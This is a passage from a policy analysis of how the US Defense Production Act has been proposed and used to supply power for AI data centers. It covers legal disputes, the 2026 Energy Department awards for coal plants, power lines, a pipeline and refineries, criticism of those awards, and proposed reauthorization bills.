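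Fist and Datta also rely on two NEPA regulations, one for emergencies and one for classified projects. The Institute for Progress (2025) cited both again in a March 15, 2025 submission on the government's AI plans. Less than a month later, the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that issued them, withdrew all its NEPA regulations. NEPA remains law, and agencies apply it through their own procedures, which can contain similar exceptions.

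Ordinary NEPA reviews have meanwhile become easier to finish. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that agencies have broad discretion over what a review covers. Anthropic treats NEPA as a smaller obstacle than local zoning. It suggests building on federal land, where projects need a NEPA review but no state or local land-use permits, because the federal government can speed up its own reviews.

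The idea that the DPA can override state law has had more success, although under Title I. In March 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026) that a DPA order can displace state laws that conflict with it. The Energy Department then ordered Sable Offshore, an oil company, to restart a pipeline that California had kept closed. A state judge ruled in April that the order did not override state rules, the Miami Herald reported. In July a federal judge took a narrow view of the act, as a power to put some contracts ahead of others, and noted that Sable had not identified any contract that the order displaced. In August another federal judge ruled that the order did override state rules, and California appealed. Goldberg (2026), in *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States*, found no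 expert who could recall a federal appeals court deciding the question.

These rulings offer limited help to data centers. A federal order gives a company a duty that state law may make impossible to carry out. A loan does not require anyone to build, so a local zoning decision conflicts with it much less clearly. The rulings also concern state law, so a victory for Sable would leave the NEPA question open.

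Using the act also carries a political risk, because later administrations can use the same power for other ends. The institute's source for the "without regard" argument was a 2022 paper from the progressive Roosevelt Institute, co-written by Dodge. That paper aimed to speed up clean energy. By March 2026, Dodge and Tucker (2026) were arguing in *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels* that the government should use the act for a wider range of energy sources.

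### A public cloud, and the cost of a cluster

Fist and Datta want to help leading AI companies build faster, while Dodge's 2024 plan aims to reduce the power of the few companies that control cloud computing. Dodge would have the government buy AI chips under Title III, use Title I to get them ahead of other customers, and run its own cloud service. Federal agencies would use the service first, and researchers and the public might use it later.

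This plan has a firmer basis in the act's text, because section 303 lets the government buy industrial resources for its own use. But the vast majority of AI chips come from TSMC, a Taiwanese company whose plants in Taiwan are not domestic sources. Buying chips would also do little to increase production. Dodge acknowledges that the purchases could displace important private uses in the near term.

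The larger problem is money. A rough estimate from the institute's figures puts the cost of a 5-gigawatt cluster at about $190 billion, not counting the power plants. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 chips that used about 30 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each. At that rate, 5 gigawatts would power about 4.2 million chips, each costing $45,000 including its share of the data center.

| Budget | Chips it would pay for | Share of a 5-gigawatt cluster |
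|---|---|---|
| DPA Fund appropriation for 2024, $588 million | 13,000 | 0.3% |
| Most the fund can carry over, $750 million | 17,000 | 0.4% |
| Defense Department's DPA request for 2027, $30.4 billion | 680,000 | 16% |

The estimate could be off by a factor of two or more. In October 2024 the institute expected a 5-gigawatt cluster to hold closer to one million chips, each using much more power, and the press reported that a 5-gigawatt project by Microsoft and OpenAI would cost $100 billion. Even at that price, the 2024 appropriation would cover 0.6 percent of a cluster's cost.

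A public research cloud would still benefit from 13,000 chips, about half as many as OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. But they would do little to weaken the largest cloud companies, and the government would have to replace the chips after about four years.

### Anthropic's last resort

Anthropic's July 2025 report gives the DPA only a small role, even though the company has a direct interest in cheap and plentiful power. Connecting a new power plant to the grid typically takes four to six years, and Anthropic wants to cut this to two or three for the largest AI training sites. The report first recommends changes that utilities could make themselves, such as connecting data centers sooner if the centers agree to use less power when the grid is under strain.

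If that failed, the president could use Title I to require utilities to make particular connections on time. Anthropic would allow this only where a training site needed the connection and had no other way to get it. It also points to an emergency power in the Federal Power Act, which the government would have to renew every 90 days. Using either power could delay other projects, because utilities have limited staff and equipment for this work.

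Anthropic's ideas for equipment makers are closer to Title III, although Anthropic does not connect them with the act. It proposes loan guarantees for manufacturers of transformers and circuit breakers, who are wary of expanding in case AI's demand for power fades. It also wants the government to commit to buying transformers, circuit breakers and turbines when prices fall below a set level, and to keep the equipment as a strategic reserve.

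The price guarantee closely resembles the aluminum contracts of the 1950s, but aluminum was easy to store and resell because many industries could use the same metal. Transformers are usually custom-built, as the Institute for Progress notes, so many of the units in a reserve might not suit a utility that needed one. The government would probably have to persuade utilities to accept standard designs before it promised to buy in bulk.

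## How the act has been used for energy since 2025

Since the start of 2025, the federal government has tried to speed up the construction of AI data centers mostly through land and permits, without using Title III. On January 14, 2025, President Biden ordered the Departments of Defense and Energy to each look for at least three sites on federal land where companies could build large AI data centers. The companies would pay for construction, add enough new clean power to match their use, and follow security rules meant to protect their models. The order resembled the bargain behind Special Compute Zones, with federal land as the incentive.

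President Trump kept the idea of using federal land but dropped the clean-power requirement. His *AI Action Plan* of July 23, 2025 called for faster environmental reviews, a stronger grid, and high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. An executive order he signed the same day revoked Biden's order and told agencies to speed up permits for AI data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, and for the power equipment that serves them. It did not make security a condition for faster permits.

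Trump's order also addressed the NEPA reviews that federal loans can trigger. It told agencies to presume that aid covering less than half of a qualifying project's cost does not make the project a federal action under NEPA. If courts accept that presumption, the government has less need for the disputed "without regard" clause. But an executive order cannot appropriate money, so any loans or grants had to come from existing programs.

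### A billion dollars and five determinations

The same month, Congress passed a budget law that appropriated $1 billion for use under the act until September 30, 2027. Republicans passed it through reconciliation, which avoids a Senate filibuster but restricts provisions unrelated to the budget. According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), they left out further instructions to stay within those rules, although they and the White House had fossil-fuel projects in mind.

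In March 2026 Trump gave Energy Secretary Chris Wright authority to offer companies financial incentives under the act. On April 20 Trump issued five determinations under section 303. The Sabin Center's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid* lists them as covering coal, petroleum, natural gas, grid equipment and large-scale energy infrastructure. In September Trump gave similar authority to Interior Secretary Doug Burgum.

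The grid determination is the closest match to what AI developers need. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026) covers transformers, transmission lines, substations, high-voltage circuit breakers and the special steel in transformer cores, along with the raw materials and tools for making them. It does not cover gas turbines. It attributes the shortage to limited domestic production, long waits for equipment, dependence on foreign suppliers and too little investment. Biden made a similar finding about transformers in 2022.

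Turbine factories might qualify under the determination on large-scale energy infrastructure, which is much vaguer. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026) covers engineering, buying and preparing sites, permitting, "early-stage risk mitigation financing instruments", domestic manufacturing and "enabling infrastructure". It classes all of these as industrial resources, materials or critical technology items. The act's definition of industrial resources includes services and processes, so engineering and permitting work could plausibly qualify. Financing instruments fit less well, because they are normally a way of paying for a resource.

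Some reports said that this determination covered data centers, but its text does not mention them. The determination could clearly support a power plant built to serve a data center, or the preparation of a site for one. To fund the data center itself, an official would have to argue that it was "energy-related" or "enabling" infrastructure, which is a weak argument for a building that consumes electricity.

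Both determinations make the required findings and then waive the rules that require them. They use the same sentence to find that action under section 303 is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical option, but neither compares it with any alternative. Because the coal awards that followed totaled $425 million, they would probably have needed their own act of Congress without the waiver.

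### What the money is for

The Energy Department announced plans for up to $742 million of the $1 billion between June and October 2026.

| Announced in 2026 | Purpose | Federal money, up to | Expected capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Repairs and upgrades at 13 coal plants | $425 million | Up to 218 megawatts added or recovered |
| June 4 | Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | $75 million | No electricity; 9 to 10 million tons of cargo a year at first |
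| October 16 | Power lines in Virginia and West Virginia | $50 million | About 290 megawatts of transmission |
| October 19 | Permits and early work for the Constitution Pipeline | $42 million | No generation; gas for about 3 million homes if built |
| October 22 | Oil refineries | $150 million | No electricity; millions of gallons of fuel a day |

The Department of Energy's *Defense Production Act Title III Project Selections* describes the twelve projects that receive the coal money. The owners are due to pay about $825 million, or two-thirds of the total cost. The largest award, $90.6 million, helps East Kentucky Power Cooperative modify two coal plants so they can also burn natural gas. Another $22.5 million goes toward replacing the control system at the Sooner plant in Oklahoma, whose operators have had to look for spare parts on eBay.

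Only two of the twelve descriptions specify how much output the work could add. New turbine parts at Flint Creek in Arkansas could add 18 megawatts. Repairs at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Cumberland plant could recover up to 200 megawatts lost to wear and damage, including a fire. The Cumberland work costs $116 million in total, or about $580 per kilowatt if it recovers the full amount. That looks like good value, since a new power plant costs much more per kilowatt.

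The other projects mainly aim to keep plants running. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Unleashing Beautiful, Clean Coal* credits the awards with saving more than 14 gigawatts of coal capacity. The capacities in the project list add up to about 12.9 gigawatts, perhaps because the list counts only the affected units at some plants. The awards saved all of this capacity only if every plant would otherwise have closed, and most of the project descriptions give no closing date.

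Still, if the repairs reduced the share of time that 12.9 gigawatts of plants spent out of service by two percentage points, the gain would equal about 260 megawatts of capacity running around the clock.

The same day, the department announced another $350 million for coal, including new plants in Alaska and West Virginia with a combined capacity of 2.85 gigawatts, Utility Dive reported. That money came from an infrastructure law rather than the DPA, so the most ambitious part of the coal program did not depend on Title III.

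The Virginia project will allow existing power lines to carry more electricity. Workers will replace old wires with ones that carry more current, and sensors will let operators adjust a line's limit as conditions change instead of using a fixed, cautious one. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026) estimates that this will add capacity one to four years sooner than conventional upgrades. It lists the project's duration as 48 months, while Roll Call describes it as a two-year project. Appalachian Power, the main utility involved, expects to receive $40 million for 14 miles of line around Lynchburg.

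The Department of Energy turned to the DPA as a Biden-era grant program was running out of money (Boudreau, 2026, *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*). In this case the act seems to have substituted for ordinary infrastructure spending.

### How much of it helps data centers

Only the coal plants and the power lines directly increase or preserve the supply of electricity. Coal plants provide firm power, which suits data centers, but their output goes to the grid and serves every customer. The description of the Sooner project lists data centers among the reasons its owner expects peak demand to rise from 6,200 megawatts in 2026 to more than 7,100 in 2030. The Virginia project has "Large Load Growth" in its name, a phrase utilities often use for data centers and big factories, but neither announcement reserves power for AI.

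The amounts are also small. The 218 megawatts from Flint Creek and Cumberland would supply about 4 percent of a 5-gigawatt cluster. The 290 megawatts in Virginia cannot be added to this total, because a transmission line only delivers power generated elsewhere.

The pipeline could help existing gas plants in the Northeast run during cold weather, when heating uses much of the gas, but developers do not expect it to operate until 2028 (Betz, 2026, *Trump administration commits up to $42M to revive stalled Northeast natural gas*). The refineries make fuel for vehicles and aircraft. The export terminal sends coal abroad, which may raise fuel prices for American power plants, if it affects them at all.

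The AI security conditions that the Institute for Progress proposed do not appear in any of the published descriptions. This is unsurprising because the money goes to utilities and fuel companies, which do not train models. A grant to a coal plant gives the government no leverage over the AI company that eventually buys the electricity. The closest thing to a security benefit is Sooner's new control system, which should be harder to hack.

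Private spending on computing is far larger than the $1 billion appropriation. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the biggest American technology companies' expected spending on computing clusters in 2026 at about $670 billion, or 2 percent of the country's GDP. At that rate, the companies would spend $1 billion in about 13 hours.

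A small sum could still matter if it removed a bottleneck, because delays are expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt American data center and found that opening a year late would cost it about $550 million over its life. At that rate, if data centers used all 290 megawatts of the new capacity in Virginia, getting it one year earlier would be worth about $1.6 billion to them, compared with a federal contribution of $50 million.

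That makes the project look like an excellent investment, but it is unclear why taxpayers should pay for it when data center owners who stood to gain $1.6 billion could easily cover $50 million themselves. The best argument for public funding is that a power line has many users, and a utility may struggle to get all of them and its regulators to agree on who should pay. Better cost-sharing rules could solve that problem without a subsidy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues likewise advise governments to remove delays rather than spend scarce public money on a lucrative industry.

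They allow for help with scarce equipment, where more production would benefit every buyer. Title III suits that task well, and the grid determination allows it, but none of the awards in the table pays for a transformer or turbine factory. About $258 million of the appropriation remains. That would not fully cover the purchase commitment in the earlier example, which could cost the government up to $300 million for a $500 million transformer factory.

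### Criticism and the administration's case

Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, objects that the government is "picking winners and losers" with the coal awards. It argues that real energy security comes from competition among power sources. David Jenkins, who leads Conservatives for Responsible Stewardship, told Utility Dive that the awards were a "total misuse" of the act to support an industry that can no longer compete.

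Wright responds that coal plants are reliable and already exist, and that closing them has raised electricity prices. This argument has some merit when demand is growing faster than companies can build new plants, because repairing an old plant can be the quickest way to get more firm power, as Cumberland shows. But critics dispute that it is cheap. Utility Dive cites a Sierra Club estimate that separate emergency orders keeping six aging fossil-fuel plants open had cost electricity customers more than $230 million by March 2026.

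The case is weaker for some awards. The government will pay $20.8 million for work on one Arizona turbine that the Energy Department lists as "routine updates and replacements". A plant owner would normally do routine work without help, so this award is hard to reconcile with the finding that industry could not be expected to act in time. In Indiana, $27.2 million will help the Merom plant prepare for future federal rules on wastewater. That may keep the plant open, but it also moves part of the cost of controlling pollution from the plant's owner to taxpayers.

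The export terminal is even harder to connect to a shortage of power. The department argues that selling coal to Asia will keep American mines open and preserve miners' skills and the railroads that serve the mines. This resembles the reasoning behind the aluminum program, in which civilian customers kept defense plants busy. But the government wanted more aluminum than the country could make, whereas the terminal is meant to find buyers for coal the country can already produce.

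The administration's main argument for the Constitution Pipeline is that it would lower energy prices. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Advancing the Constitution Pipeline to Strengthen National Security* (2026) reports that New England households paid 28 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity in July 2026, compared with a national average of about 18 cents. During a winter storm that January, natural gas cost more than twice as much near Boston as in Pennsylvania. The department expects the pipeline to save consumers about $165 million a year and nearly $5 billion in total, which implies about 30 years of savings.

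Even if those savings are realistic, lack of money does not seem to have stopped the pipeline. New York denied it a water permit in 2016, and its developer, Williams, canceled it in 2020 before reviving it in 2025. State regulators filed objections again in January 2026. Oil & Gas Watch's *Proposed 125-mile Constitution Pipeline to receive $42 million in taxpayer funding* (2026) points out that the Energy Department did not explain why Williams needed public money in a year when it reported record first-quarter results. Federal money can pay for environmental studies and engineering, but it does not oblige New York to approve the pipeline.

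The October announcements also came shortly before the midterm elections. Roll Call found that officials promoted several of them alongside Republicans in contested races. Representative Mike Lawler, who was in a tight race in New York, joined Wright and Burgum for the pipeline announcement. Representative John McGuire, whose Virginia seat analysts considered potentially vulnerable, appeared with Wright in Lynchburg. Vice President Vance announced support for a refinery in Tyler, Texas, while campaigning for the Republican Senate candidate there, before the department had given an amount or a detailed plan.

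This is suggestive, but it does not show that politics decided the awards. Politicians of both parties like to announce projects before elections, and a refinery can expand only where it already is. Vance argued that the Tyler expansion would lower fuel costs and help supply the military. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) presents the $150 million as a way to lower prices and strengthen the fuel supply, though officials had not yet chosen the recipients. Outsiders have little to check these claims against, because Congress set no criteria for the $1 billion and the waiver removed the usual notice to the committees that oversee the act.

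Grabow's complaint about the act's widening scope also applies to these awards. The administration replies that the country faces an energy emergency, which Trump declared on his first day in office, and that inadequate supplies leave it exposed to hostile foreign powers. The awards probably have an adequate legal basis. But politicians' views on whether they are a good use of a defense law tend to follow their views on energy. Some members of Congress also objected when Biden used Title III for clean energy, according to the Congressional Research Service.

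### Short renewals and a rewrite

Congress struggled to keep the act in force while the administration expanded its use. Most of the act lapsed in October 2025, for only the second time in 40 years. A stopgap funding law signed on November 12 restored the lapsed provisions until January 30, 2026. In December, the annual defense law extended them to September 2026, according to a history of the act by Taxpayers for Common Sense.

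The current extension is shorter and lasts until December 11. It came in another stopgap law, signed on September 2, 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, so opposition to the act does not explain the short renewal. Because the law holds most federal programs at their 2026 levels, the much larger DPA budget the Defense Department wants for 2027 will have to wait.

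If the act expires, contracts that the government has already signed remain in force because the act protects them, but officials cannot make new commitments. The department may therefore be unable to commit the refinery money if it has not signed contracts by December 11. A manufacturer negotiating over a new factory faces the same risk and may hesitate to plan a plant that will run for decades around a program that Congress renews for ten weeks at a time.

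H.R. 7688 would extend the act to September 30, 2031. It would also let the DPA Fund carry over $2 billion a year instead of $750 million, and raise the standing authorization from $133 million to $250 million. These changes would make it easier to save up for a large program, though the new carryover limit would still be tiny compared with what AI companies spend.

The bill would shift much of the authority over Title III from the president to an interagency committee and make the Treasury Secretary the manager of the DPA Fund. It would require a public dashboard of agencies' actions under the act and a yearly analysis of how effective the fund's investments were. It would also bar support for companies in which the president, the vice president, committee members or their close relatives own at least 20 percent of any class of shares. Together with the end of the waiver, these changes would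 make awards like those of 2026 easier to scrutinize but would not prevent them, because the committee's members would still belong to the administration.

Title I would become somewhat harder to use, because the president could prioritize orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Trump's energy emergency would presumably meet that test, so the change might not block priority ratings for turbines or transformers while the emergency lasts. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June 2026 would have added a similar rewrite to the annual defense bill, generally limiting government control over the civilian distribution of any material to one year.

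One provision of H.R. 7688 bears directly on the dispute over environmental review. It would let the president waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up purchases of critical technologies and permits for the infrastructure needed to produce them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill does not define which regulations are relevant or which permits the president could waive. A chip factory might well qualify, but a data center would have a weaker claim because it mostly uses critical technology made by others.
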